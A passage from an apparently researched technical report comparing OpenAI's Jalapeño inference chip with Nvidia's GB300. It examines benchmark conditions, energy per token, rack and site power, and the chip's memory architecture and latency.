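Some of the test conditions favoured Jalapeño. OpenAI compared the chips without speculative decoding, which Nvidia systems normally use. This hardly changes Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput, but it substantially raises the latency ratios and accounts for most of the ratio of 104. Jalapeño's immature software and hardware worked against it. The effect of the short requests is unknown because OpenAI has published no results for agent traffic.

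### Who ran the test

OpenAI ran the tests on its own chips and chose what to publish. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in the laboratory, which makes invented or mistimed results unlikely. They also confirmed that all three models scored as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This matters because a chip can gain speed by rounding its numbers more coarsely, which can lead to wrong answers. But GSM8K problems are only a few sentences long, so they would not reveal errors that appear only with long prompts.

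InferenceX normally does more than witness a test. Its logs are public, every point on its charts comes with an accuracy check, according to Quilici and colleagues, and most configurations follow published recipes that any customer can use. But Jalapeño runs on Teacup, OpenAI's internal serving software, and outsiders can't buy or rent the chip, so nobody can currently repeat the test without OpenAI's cooperation. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that OpenAI hasn't ruled out a broader rollout but expects to be busy for a long time.

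The Nvidia side of the comparison is easier to trust because OpenAI apparently didn't test Nvidia's hardware itself. A company that tests a rival's chips can tune them badly, on purpose or through inexperience. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI measured Jalapeño against the July 2026 frontier for other chips, so it apparently used InferenceX's public results. SemiAnalysis lists OpenAI among InferenceX's supporters, but engineers from Nvidia and AMD also contribute to the benchmark.

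The greater risk is that OpenAI left out models or request shapes on which Jalapeño did less well. It could have done so because SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of tests, but there is no evidence that OpenAI did.

### Speculative decoding

Published accounts disagree about whether the Nvidia systems used speculative decoding. The charts in OpenAI's appendix label all three headline comparisons STP, for single-token prediction, which means decoding without speculation, and the Nvidia speeds fit that label. ServeTheHome reported in its notes on the talk that the Nvidia systems used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not, but this is correct only for an additional DeepSeek R1 comparison that OpenAI showed in the same talk. Shan and colleagues add to the confusion by plotting Jalapeño without speculative decoding against each rival's best configuration with it.

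| Comparison | Jalapeño | Nvidia systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's headline results for all three models | Without | Without |
| OpenAI's additional DeepSeek R1 result | Without | With |
| SemiAnalysis' headline chart | Without | With |

Leaving speculative decoding out on both sides is a reasonable way to compare hardware, since it removes differences between draft models, but it is a poor guide to the performance an Nvidia customer would get. Every rival's best configuration in SemiAnalysis' chart uses speculative decoding, and Nvidia's own benchmark data for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, is labelled "mtp".

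OpenAI also compared Jalapeño without speculative decoding against the GB300 with it. According to ServeTheHome, Jalapeño still had 1.5 times the peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times lower end-to-end latency. Without speculative decoding on either chip, the ratios were 1.7 and 3.6. The technique therefore raised the GB300's peak throughput by only about 11%, but cut its shortest time to a complete answer from 5.99 seconds to about 3.6. This pattern is expected because, with many users in a batch, the arithmetic units have little spare capacity for checking drafts.

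The effect is much larger at high speeds per user. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Speculative decoding* compares the GB300 with and without the technique at three speeds. The throughput figures are tokens per second per chip:

| Speed per user | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the three | 6,821 | 13,357 | 2.0× |
| Middle | 560 | 8,316 | 14.9× |
| Highest | 180 | 3,821 | 21.2× |

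The 180 in the last row is close to the 165 tokens per second per package that OpenAI's data imply for the GB300 at its top speed of 169 tokens per second per user. If the two tests used the same request shape, the table roughly shows how speculative decoding changes the ratio of 104. The GB300's 3,821 tokens per second come to about 2,700 per kilowatt of rated power. Jalapeño processed 12,258 per kilowatt at 169 tokens per second per user, so it would still lead by about 4.5 times at that speed, without using speculative decoding itself.

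Other models may gain more or less from speculative decoding. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Speculative Decoding* reports a 575% increase in the GB300's throughput, to nearly seven times the original, at one speed with the 8k/1k shape. It also notes that the technique can help or hurt, depending on how many drafted tokens the large model accepts.

OpenAI has not published results with both systems using speculative decoding. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI expects the technique to reduce Jalapeño's latency by another factor of three to five at the same efficiency, but it improved the GB300's shortest latency by a factor of only about 1.7. If Jalapeño's decode sped up as much as the GB300's did, and prefill took as long as before, its answer on DeepSeek R1 would take about 1.1 seconds instead of 1.65. Jalapeño would then lead on latency by a factor of about 3.4, close to the headline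 figure of 3.6. The headline figure may therefore be roughly right for two systems that both use speculative decoding, even though the test left it out.

### Short requests and the missing agent test

The 8k/1k test uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Quilici and colleagues report a median prompt of 88,000 tokens in the AgentX runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Shan and colleagues call the 8k/1k shape much easier to tune for. They had seen no AgentX run on Jalapeño.

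AMD's experience shows that results on single-turn requests can carry over poorly to agent traffic. Its MI355X processor ran the large Chinese model Kimi K3 on short, single-turn requests from the day the model was released. But during the first week, Quilici and colleagues found the standard open-source serving software unusable on the same processor for long sessions with many turns. AMD had also spent six months improving its software for splitting prefill and decode between servers, and had made great progress on the 8k/1k test. On agent traffic, the one such setup that Quilici and colleagues describe did slightly better than an ordinary server with many users, but worse at low latency.

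Jalapeño's lead wouldn't necessarily shrink. Nvidia's racks also lost ground to its smaller servers on one model in AgentX. Jalapeño has at least 50% more memory per rated watt than the GB300, with 216 gibibytes for 700 watts against 288 gigabytes for 1,400 watts. That leaves more room for the KV caches of long sessions, but the benefit depends on routing and cache management, which the 8k/1k test hardly exercises.

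AgentX came out only a day before OpenAI's results, which partly excuses its absence from them. But Nvidia and AMD had results ready for the release, and developers had already used the benchmark for months to improve their serving software. OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño with interactive agents in mind, so an agent benchmark would be the more relevant test.

### The choice of models

Shan and colleagues object that the three models are not the most advanced open ones. Nvidia and AMD have published AgentX results for two much larger models:

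| Model | Total weights | Tested on Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 670 billion | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | No |

Larger and newer models are harder to get running on a new chip. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s, so it has to run across several servers, and Quilici and colleagues describe its early B200 results as very poor. The software couldn't yet combine speculative decoding with the method used to split the model. Testing older models spared OpenAI such problems, but Nvidia had also had more time to prepare for them. DeepSeek's large model and GPT-OSS 120B were ordinary choices, since both had been in the benchmark from its launch.

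OpenAI replies that it did not co-design Jalapeño with any of the three models. They weren't part of the original production plan, and OpenAI says its engineers, using its coding agent Codex, brought them to high performance within two months. DeepSeek R1 is the most convincing case. It uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the KV cache, and Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no kernels for it until preparing this benchmark. A chip that suited only OpenAI's models would probably have done badly on DeepSeek R1, but Jalapeño's latency lead was larger there than on OpenAI's own model, GPT-OSS, although the two comparisons used different Nvidia chips.

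The three results are therefore decent evidence that the chip is not limited to one company's models. They are weaker evidence about the newest models, which have more weights and sometimes use other forms of attention. OpenAI says that each new model family still needs new kernels and specific optimization.

### A new chip against established software

Jalapeño had been running in the laboratory for only about three months. Shan and colleagues report that its throughput at some speeds per user more than doubled in less than two weeks. OpenAI's engineers went from splitting a model across 8 chips to splitting it across 32 in eight days. A test two weeks earlier would have given a much weaker result at those speeds, and a later one might give a stronger one. Nvidia's programmers had already been tuning Blackwell on this benchmark since 2025.

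OpenAI also tested early hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's Hot Chips report, the laboratory chips run at 1.70 gigahertz, and OpenAI plans to raise this to as much as 1.80, about 6% faster. Shan and colleagues expect the next revision to do about 25% more work per watt than the version OpenAI tested. If it does, and the GB300 doesn't improve, Jalapeño's peak throughput per kilowatt would rise from 1.5–1.7 times the GB300's to about 1.9–2.1 times.

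Nvidia's software is still improving, though, and OpenAI compared its August results with a July baseline. Quilici and colleagues describe updates after 21 August that moved Nvidia's B200 ahead of AMD's MI355X in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A month of updates can change a close ranking, but it is less likely to reverse a lead of 1.5 times on models that Nvidia's engineers have already had many months to tune.

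The two sides also tuned their software differently, which probably favored Jalapeño. OpenAI wrote kernels, some about 3,000 lines long, for these particular models, while InferenceX mostly tests Nvidia's chips with general software that has to serve many customers. The results may still reflect how OpenAI will use the chip, since a company that serves a few models at very large scale can justify tuning each one. They would be a less reliable guide for a company that runs many models and has few kernel engineers.

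### Nvidia's response and later results

On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the day after OpenAI's talk, an analyst mentioned OpenAI's claim that Jalapeño had beaten Blackwell and asked how Nvidia could keep investing in AI companies that develop competing chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered that "we're building something very different". He said that many custom chips handle only inference for one cloud or one service, while Nvidia's platform covers everything from data preparation and training to agents, and is available in every cloud.

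Huang did not dispute OpenAI's figures or how it obtained them. That is weak evidence in their favor, because the question was about investments and Nvidia has little reason to attack a customer. On the same call, Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. Huang's argument is about flexibility, which a benchmark of three language models can't measure. Most criticism of the comparison itself has come from outside Nvidia. The Next Web and TechRadar both point out that OpenAI didn't test against Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor.

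SemiAnalysis doesn't appear to have published any AgentX or newer InferenceX results for Jalapeño since August. Late that month, Quilici and colleagues promised an AgentX update within three to four weeks, with new results from AMD and Nvidia, but did not mention Jalapeño.

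## What does 700 watts against 1,400 watts mean for electricity use?

The power ratings alone are a poor guide to electricity use because a GB300 package contains two large compute dies and a Jalapeño package contains one. Both chips are rated at 700 watts per compute die. Electricity use depends on how much energy each chip needs per token. On DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput, Jalapeño needs about 40% less energy per token than the GB300 based on the chips' rated power alone, and about 20% less when the rest of the rack is included. OpenAI is short of power for its data centers, so it will probably use the gain to serve more requests rather than to cut its consumption.

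### Energy per token

A chip's power rating is a poor guide to how much electricity it uses per token. Nvidia's older H200 has the same 700-watt rating as Jalapeño, according to a chart in MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026). When Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 at 30 tokens per second per user, a rack of GB200s, rated at 1,200 watts each, processed about eight times as many tokens per megawatt as an H200 server. Some of that gain came from the GB200 using four-bit weights while the H200 used eight-bit ones.

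The useful measure is tokens per joule, which equals tokens per second per watt, so OpenAI's per-kilowatt results already measure energy efficiency. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt equal 19.6 tokens per joule. This count includes input and output tokens, and about one in nine is an output token. Multiplying the energy per token by about nine gives the energy per output token, including the energy used to read the prompt.

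| DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput and rated chip power | Jalapeño | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed tokens per joule | 19.6 | 11.8 |
| Joules per mixed token | 0.051 | 0.085 |
| Joules per output token, including its share of prefill | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Energy per request of about 8,300 tokens | 0.12 Wh | 0.20 Wh |

These figures apply only to heavily loaded chips. At 169 tokens per second per user, the GB300's top speed in the test, the same calculation gives 0.73 joules per output token for Jalapeño and 76 for the GB300. The GB300 figure is too high because the calculation uses the chip's full rated power, and a nearly empty GB300 draws less than that.

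### Rated power and measured power

A power rating is a design limit that engineers use to size the cooling and power supply, and a chip often draws less. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts, 79% of its 700-watt rating, on the workloads it tested. At 550 watts, the DeepSeek R1 result improves to 25 tokens per joule and 0.36 joules per output token.

OpenAI gives no matching figure for the GB300, so its published ratio holds for actual energy use only if both chips draw the same share of their rated power. That share varied widely in tests of related Nvidia chips. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured the B300, a 1,100-watt version of the same GPU for ordinary eight-GPU servers. It drew 95 to 97% of its rating on ViT-Large, a large image model, but 36 to 53% on some older kinds of image-recognition network. For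 the H100, *The 1/W Law* (2026) uses measurements of 43% when idle and 86% when busy serving a language model.

The next table applies some of these shares to the GB300's 1,400-watt rating and compares the result with Jalapeño at 550 watts.

| Share of its rating that the GB300 draws | Power | Jalapeño's lead in tokens per joule on DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, like the B300 on ViT-Large | 1,358 W | 2.1× |
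| 86%, like a busy H100 | 1,204 W | 1.8× |
| 79%, the same share as Jalapeño | 1,100 W | 1.7× |
| 53%, the top of the B300's low range | 742 W | 1.1× |
| 47% | 660 W | None |

The upper rows are more plausible. The B300 drew little power on workloads where it also performed badly, and Zand and colleagues traced the problem to individual kernels. At peak throughput in the 8k/1k test, the GB300 runs well-tuned software and spends much of its time on prefill, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Dividing by rated power may therefore have understated Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput.

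At the other end of the curve, using rated power probably exaggerates Jalapeño's lead, because a GB300 with one request in progress may draw little more than it does when idle. If it drew 43% of its rated power, the same share as an idle H100, and Jalapeño drew 550 watts, the ratio of 104 on DeepSeek R1 would fall to about 57.

Idle power also matters, because traffic rises and falls. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI argued in its talk that using separate chips for separate phases wastes energy, since an idle chip still has to power its memory and network links. Jalapeño handles every phase and switches off the blocks that the current phase doesn't need. The argument is sensible, but the benchmark can't test it, because the load stays constant in each run. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include an idle power figure for the chip.

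The 550 watts may rise before deployment, because OpenAI plans to increase the chip's clock speed by up to 6%. A better comparison would measure both systems' power at the electrical supply while they run the same test. TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure* describes this kind of measurement for a B300 server running DeepSeek R1 and two other models, with meters on both power inputs. OpenAI has not published an equivalent test of Jalapeño.

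### Power for the whole rack

Both chips need host processors, network switches, power converters and cooling. Shan and colleagues report that a rack of 128 Jalapeños draws 130 kilowatts, and a second rack, which holds the chips' host processors, draws 31 kilowatts. Together the racks draw roughly 160 kilowatts, or about 1,250 watts per Jalapeño.

Lenovo's product guide rates a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs at 135 kilowatts, or 1,875 watts per GPU, with peaks of up to 155 kilowatts. A datasheet for Supermicro's version, *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), lists 132 to 140 kilowatts, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists up to 140.

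Dividing each package's peak throughput by these figures reduces Jalapeño's lead:

| Power counted | Jalapeño, per chip | GB300, per chip | Lead on DeepSeek R1 | Lead on Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power | 700 W | 1,400 W | 1.67× | 1.53× |
| Racks, usual figures | 1,250 W | 1,875 W | 1.25× | 1.15× |
| Racks, highest figures | 1,406 W | 2,153 W | 1.28× | 1.17× |

The last row uses the GB300's peak of 155 kilowatts. For Jalapeño, it replaces the host rack's 31 kilowatts with the 50 that OpenAI sets aside for that rack. Mixing the rows would be misleading. For example, comparing Jalapeño's highest figure with the GB300's usual one would cut the DeepSeek lead to 1.11.

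The lead shrinks because the supporting equipment uses about as much power for a small chip as for a large one. It adds 550 watts to each Jalapeño, or 79% of the chip's rating, and 475 watts to each GB300, or 34% of its rating. About 240 of Jalapeño's 550 watts go to the host rack. The chip rack uses the rest, probably in large part for the network switches.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jalapeño. Its racks contain switches and optical links that can join 2,048 chips across 16 racks, while the GB300's fast internal network ends at the rack. Connecting many GB300 racks requires extra equipment, which the 135 kilowatts may not cover. The basis of the 130 kilowatts for Jalapeño's chip rack is also unclear. If it assumes 700 watts per chip, running the chips at 550 watts would save 19 kilowatts, or 12% of the total for both racks.

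The next revision of the chip is expected to do 25% more work per watt. If that means more tokens at the same power, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek per rack kilowatt would rise from 1.25 times to about 1.56 times. If it means the same number of tokens at 560 watts, the lead would rise only to about 1.4 times, because the rack's switches and host processors would still draw as much power as before.

### SemiAnalysis's measure per megawatt

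For InferenceX's per-megawatt measure, Chen and colleagues add up the power ratings of the GPUs, host processors, network and other equipment, plus the power for cooling and electrical losses. The total is an estimate of the capacity an operator has to reserve. They point out that decode should never push a system to its full rating, because memory speed limits decode.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kilowatts per GB300 on this basis, 13% more than each chip's share of Lenovo's rack rating. At that power, the GB300's peak on DeepSeek R1 is about 7.8 million mixed tokens per second per megawatt. If Jalapeño's racks also needed 13% more, each chip would take about 1.41 kilowatts, and the system would process about 9.7 million tokens per second per megawatt. That would still be 1.25 times the GB300's figure, because the same percentage applies to both.

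SemiAnalysis's own comparison is more favorable to Jalapeño. On GPT-OSS 120B, Shan and colleagues report nearly twice the GB200's highest throughput per megawatt. SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts the GB200 at 1.87 kilowatts in total. Jalapeño processes only 11% more tokens per package than the GB200 on this model, so it would have to use about 1.1 kilowatts in total to deliver 1.9 times the throughput per megawatt. Shan and colleagues' rack figures imply 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, which would lower the ratio to about 1.7. Their chart may use rated chip power, as OpenAI's does, or a lower estimate for the racks.

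### Why power limits the number of chips

Shan and colleagues write that power limits OpenAI's data centers more than money or floor space does. A company can order more chips much faster than it can get a larger grid connection. Before a large site can draw more power, the utility may have to build or upgrade substations and lines, and the site needs transformers to bring the voltage down. The operator also has to install enough cooling for the extra heat, and enough batteries and backup generators to keep the machines running through a power cut. Whichever of these has the least capacity limits how much power the whole site can use.

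Delays in connecting to the grid have led some companies to install gas turbines or other generators at the data center, so they can start running chips before the grid connection is ready. Shan and colleagues give the example of xAI's Colossus 2, which depends heavily on such generators because its grid connection is far behind schedule.

Much of a data center's power may never reach a chip. In MUFG's breakdown, servers use 55 to 60% and cooling uses 30 to 35%, with most of the rest going to storage and networking. NVIDIA writes that only about 60% of grid electricity may do useful AI work, although it is promoting software that it says can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. MUFG expects computing equipment to use more than 90% of the power in new sites built for liquid-cooled racks. Liquid carries away about 90% of the heat in Lenovo's GB300 rack, and the water can be warm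 enough that the site may not need chillers.

Electricity is a small part of the total cost of owning and running an AI system. Chen and colleagues put electricity and data-center rent together at less than 20% of that total, and they estimate that a chip that processes 20% fewer tokens per megawatt raises it by less than 4%. Processing 25% more tokens per megawatt therefore saves only a few percent of total cost for an operator with power to spare, but it lets an operator who has run out of power process 25% more tokens with the same power connection.

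### A 100-megawatt site

Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts. Suppose a site has a 100-megawatt connection and good liquid cooling, so that 90 megawatts reach the racks. Suppose also that it runs DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput with the 8k/1k request shape and no speculative decoding.

| | Jalapeño | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per system | 160 kW (128 chips in two racks) | 135 kW (72 GPUs in one rack) |
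| Systems in 90 MW | 562 | 666 |
| Chips | about 71,900 | about 48,000 |
| Mixed tokens per second | 989 million | 791 million |
| Output tokens per second | 110 million | 88 million |
| Completed requests per second | about 119,000 | about 95,000 |

SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.12 kilowatts per GB300 gives nearly the same number of GPUs, about 47,200. Dividing 100 megawatts by the chip ratings alone would give 143,000 Jalapeños and 71,000 GB300s, far more than the site could power. It would also give twice as many Jalapeños as GB300s, when the site could power only 1.5 times as many.

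Cooling can matter more than the choice of chip. If the same site lost as much power to cooling as in MUFG's breakdown, only about 63 megawatts would reach the racks. The site would then process about 690 million tokens per second with Jalapeños, less than the well-cooled site would with GB300s.

The gap between the chips is much larger for a fast service. At 169 tokens per second per user, the Jalapeño site could handle about 450,000 requests at a time and the GB300 site fewer than 6,000 without speculative decoding. Operators would use speculative decoding on GB300s, because it makes them far more efficient at this speed. The GB300 site could then handle about 130,000 requests, if SemiAnalysis's results with speculative decoding used the same request shape. The Jalapeño site would still handle about 3.4 times as many without speculative decoding.

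All these figures are based on every chip being busy all the time. A real site needs spare capacity for failures and traffic spikes, and many of its chips may be mostly idle at night.

### Would better efficiency lower total electricity use?

Jalapeño would reduce electricity use for a fixed amount of work. Matching the output of the 100-megawatt Jalapeño site with GB300s would take about 125 megawatts. A company that has to process a set number of documents each month could use 20% less electricity with Jalapeño and would have no reason to process more because of the chip's efficiency.

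But efficiency can also increase demand, which economists call the rebound effect. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use by making steam power worthwhile for more purposes. In AI, the effect could come from lower prices, better service or the power limit itself.

Better energy efficiency probably won't lower prices enough to increase usage much. If electricity and rent make up less than 20% of the total cost, using 20% less power per token lowers the cost per token by at most about 4%. Demand would have to be extremely sensitive to price for a 4% cut to increase usage by the 25% needed to cancel the energy saving. Jalapeño may lower costs in other ways, for example by letting OpenAI avoid paying Nvidia's high profit margins, but those savings don't come from energy efficiency.

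Faster service could have a larger effect. OpenAI expects quicker answers to make new uses possible, and Friar describes a cycle in which better products increase demand and usage. These are a company's expectations about its own products, and neither OpenAI nor Friar estimates how much usage would grow.

The power limit is the strongest reason to expect no saving. If OpenAI already has more demand than it can serve, it will use any capacity that a more efficient chip frees up. A 100-megawatt site would draw close to 100 megawatts with either chip, or up to 876 gigawatt-hours a year, and the more efficient chip would only produce more tokens with that power. OpenAI says Jalapeño will help it "serve more demand" and that it needs more computing from every available source, including Nvidia. In June, it described the chip as the first step in a platform that will expand over the coming years.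 According to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*, OpenAI is now discussing about 300 megawatts of the chips for a single data center.

Recent history also makes a fall in total electricity use unlikely. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks do up to 25 times as much work per watt as its previous generation, Hopper, on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even a much smaller gain would have cut electricity use sharply if demand had stayed the same. Yet Nvidia describes power as an inescapable constraint on AI infrastructure, and Shan and colleagues report that it currently limits OpenAI. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused demand to grow, since AI models also became more capable and people found more uses for them. But demand has grown fast enough to offset efficiency gains far larger than Jalapeño's.

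Jalapeño could still use less electricity than GB300s would if OpenAI served the same demand with them, so fewer new power plants and data centers would be needed. Actual consumption would fall only if demand grew more slowly than efficiency, or if OpenAI retired older chips without replacing them.

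## What is inside the chip, and why does it answer quickly?

Jalapeño answers quickly mainly because its cores spend less time waiting for data and for one another. Its memory is also nearly twice as fast as the GB300's, but this explains little of Jalapeño's lead when the system has a single user.

### The specifications

When OpenAI showed the package in June, Tom's Hardware made out six HBM modules around the compute die and two blank dies that only support the structure. TSMC makes the compute die on N3P, a refined version of its 3-nanometer process. Shan and colleagues describe the die as reticle-sized, or about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, roughly 26 by 33 millimeters. Dies this large often have defects, so OpenAI designed the chip to keep working with some faulty cores or memory channels switched off.

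| | Jalapeño | GPU in the GB300 | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | Cost and size of the package |
| Four-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops | 15 petaflops | Prefill, and decode with many users |
| HBM capacity | 216 GiB (232 GB) | 288 GB | Size of the model and number of KV caches |
| HBM bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | Decode |
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W | Number of chips a site can run |
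| Arithmetic per rated watt | 19 teraflops | 11 teraflops | Throughput per kilowatt in prefill |
| Bandwidth per rated watt | 22 GB/s | 5.7 GB/s | Throughput per kilowatt in decode |

The bandwidth comes from six stacks of HBM4. Each stack has 2,048 data lines that each carry 10 gigabits per second, so the six stacks together deliver 15.4 terabytes per second.

Jalapeño has 1.8 times the GB300's arithmetic per watt and 3.9 times its bandwidth per watt. The arithmetic ratio is close to Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 to 1.7 times at peak throughput, which depends mostly on arithmetic. The bandwidth ratio reflects a design that favors decode. With four-bit weights, Jalapeño has to use each weight it fetches for about 230 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit, compared with about 500 for the GB300. Jalapeño can therefore keep its arithmetic units fully busy with smaller batches.

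OpenAI ran the benchmarks on A0, the first version of the chip. The next version, B0, was already in production in August and is expected to do about 25% more work per watt. Shan and colleagues attribute the 13.4 petaflops figure to B0, while ServeTheHome lists it without naming a version, so calculations that use it may overstate what the tested chips could do.

### The MXFP4 format

The 13.4-petaflop figure applies only to numbers in the MXFP4 format. Each number's four bits store a plus or minus sign and one of eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6). To cover a wider range, every block of 32 numbers shares an eight-bit scale, which is always a power of two. A block therefore takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number.

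If a block's scale is 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.011 becomes 1.5/128, or about 0.0117, and a weight of 0.024 becomes 3/128, or about 0.0234. The errors are about 7% and 2%. A model can tolerate many small errors like these, but not always, so SemiAnalysis checked accuracy.

In MXFP8, the eight-bit version of the format, Jalapeño reaches 3.4 petaflops, a quarter of its four-bit speed. Tom's Hardware's Hot Chips report lists 10 petaflops at eight bits for the GB300's GPU. That figure probably includes the speedup from skipping zeros, but even half of it would exceed Jalapeño's. Jalapeño would therefore lose much of its prefill advantage on models that need eight-bit arithmetic.

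### How fast could the memory alone make it?

During decode, a system has to read every weight that the next token uses. If nothing else took any time, its speed for one user would be

tokens per second = number of chips × bandwidth per chip ÷ bytes of weights read per token

DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, which take up 19.7 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each. Shan and colleagues describe runs with a model split across 8 chips and later across 32. The measured 700 tokens per second is far below the maximum possible speed for either setup.

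| | 8 chips | 32 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Combined bandwidth | 123 TB/s | 493 TB/s |
| Time to read 19.7 GB | 0.16 ms | 0.04 ms |
| Ceiling for one user | about 6,300 tokens/s | about 25,000 tokens/s |
| Measured speed as a share of the ceiling | 11% | 3% |

Changing the assumptions doesn't close the gap. If every weight took eight bits, the ceiling for 8 chips would still be about 3,300 tokens per second. DeepSeek R1's compressed KV cache for an 8,000-token prompt is about 0.6 gigabytes, so even if each chip had to read all of it, that would add only 0.04 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take less than a thousandth of a millisecond at the chips' rated speed.

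Most of the time per token is spent between memory reads. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers, and each needs the result of the one before. At 1.43 milliseconds per token, a layer takes about 23 microseconds. Reading the weights on 8 chips takes 2.6 of those, and the remaining 20 or so go to delays such as fetching the first data, waiting for the slowest core and exchanging messages with other chips. Faster memory hardly shortens these delays.

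The same calculation for the GB300 shows where Jalapeño's lead comes from. The table assumes eight packages each for Jalapeño and the GB300, roughly the number OpenAI's data imply for the GB300 at its top speed.

| DeepSeek R1, one user | Time between tokens | Reading the weights | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | 1.43 ms | 0.16 ms | 1.27 ms |
| GB300 | 5.90 ms | 0.31 ms | 5.59 ms |

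Faster memory accounts for only 0.15 milliseconds of the 4.47-millisecond difference between Jalapeño and the GB300. If Jalapeño used 32 chips, "everything else" would rise to 1.39 milliseconds, still only a quarter of the GB300's figure. Some of this time is probably memory traffic too, because real reads rarely run at full speed, but reads would have to be very slow to account for most of it.

The speeds of the single-kernel program TileRT on other Nvidia chips suggest that software causes part of the GB300's delay. OpenAI uses a similar technique on Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues describe a "gigakernel" that repeats the decode loop on the chip, so the host processor doesn't have to start each step. The fourfold difference in waiting time therefore reflects both hardware and software, and the published results aren't enough to separate their effects.

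### OpenAI's own ceiling

OpenAI presented a similar calculation at Hot Chips. ServeTheHome reports a ceiling of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second per user for 128 chips without speculative decoding, and 5,000 to 10,000 with it. OpenAI acknowledged that the real system falls well short of both.

OpenAI's ceiling is lower than the 25,000 above, despite the larger number of chips, because OpenAI assumed the system reads the whole model for every token. The slide used a combined bandwidth of more than 1 petabyte per second. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so the chips could read it about 2,000 times per second. At eight bits, they could read it about 1,000 times per second.

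That assumption is too strict for one user of a mixture-of-experts model but reasonable for a busy system. DeepSeek R1 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in most layers. If the choices were random, the tokens of 50 users would together need about 80% of the experts. Reading the roughly 285 gigabytes needed per step would then take 2.3 milliseconds on 8 chips and 0.6 on 32. Bandwidth therefore matters a great deal for a large batch, but with a single user, most of the time per step comes from fixed delays.

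In June, OpenAI said the architecture would achieve "realized utilization much closer to theoretical peak performance". The results support this only at some loads. With one user and eight packages of each chip, Jalapeño reaches 11% of its bandwidth ceiling on DeepSeek R1, and the GB300 reaches about 5%. At peak throughput, both chips use about 8% of their rated four-bit arithmetic. Jalapeño's share is based on 13,749 tokens per second and about 74 billion operations per token, not counting those that compare it with earlier tokens. Because the two shares are about equal, Jalapeño's lead in work per watt at peak seems to come from its higher arithmetic rating per watt rather than from fuller use of its arithmetic units.

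### Where a GPU's cores wait

Any core in a GPU can read any address in one shared memory, and a large shared cache, called L2, keeps recently used data on the processor. A programmer doesn't need to know which memory stack holds a particular number. But requests from more than a hundred cores compete for the same paths, and a request may have to cross the whole chip.

GPUs normally hide these delays by keeping many groups of threads ready, so the core can work on one group while another waits for data. An engineer who writes as zartbot explains in *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning Inference Chips") that this requires enough independent work. A small batch doesn't provide it, so the chip can stall without fully using its arithmetic units or its memory.

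The article expands on a slide in which OpenAI criticized three features of existing chips. The first is competition for shared memory. Nvidia has split the L2 cache into parts since its Ampere generation, and zartbot puts the extra delay for reaching another part at about 200 clock cycles on Hopper and nearly 400 on Blackwell. The second is memory fences, points where cores wait until earlier writes are visible to all of them. Because GPU cores run independently, the hardware has to check each one. The third is that many cores must send messages to other chips through a few shared units, where queues form.

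The L2 delay is probably one of the smaller problems. On a chip that runs at about 2 gigahertz, 400 cycles take 0.2 microseconds. Even ten such delays in each of DeepSeek R1's 61 layers would add only about 0.12 milliseconds per token, a small part of the GB300's 5.59 milliseconds. Synchronization and communication between chips probably add more time, though neither OpenAI nor zartbot gives a breakdown.

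zartbot is a longstanding critic of Nvidia's design, but also calls these delays the price of generality and says that each decision behind them was right at the time. Shared memory made it much easier to write parallel programs, and that helped Nvidia succeed.

### Memory in slices

OpenAI divided Jalapeño into 64 slices of cores and gave each slice a short path to its own part of the HBM. An equal share for each slice is 3.4 gibibytes of memory and about 240 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. This is a non-uniform memory access (NUMA) design, meaning that a core reaches nearby memory faster than distant memory. According to zartbot, OpenAI left out the L2 cache.

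Two networks connect the slices. One handles only collective operations, in which many cores contribute data and share the result, such as adding up 64 partial sums. The other is a general network for less regular traffic, and it also leads to the links between chips. In simplified form, multiplying a token's data by a weight matrix works like this:

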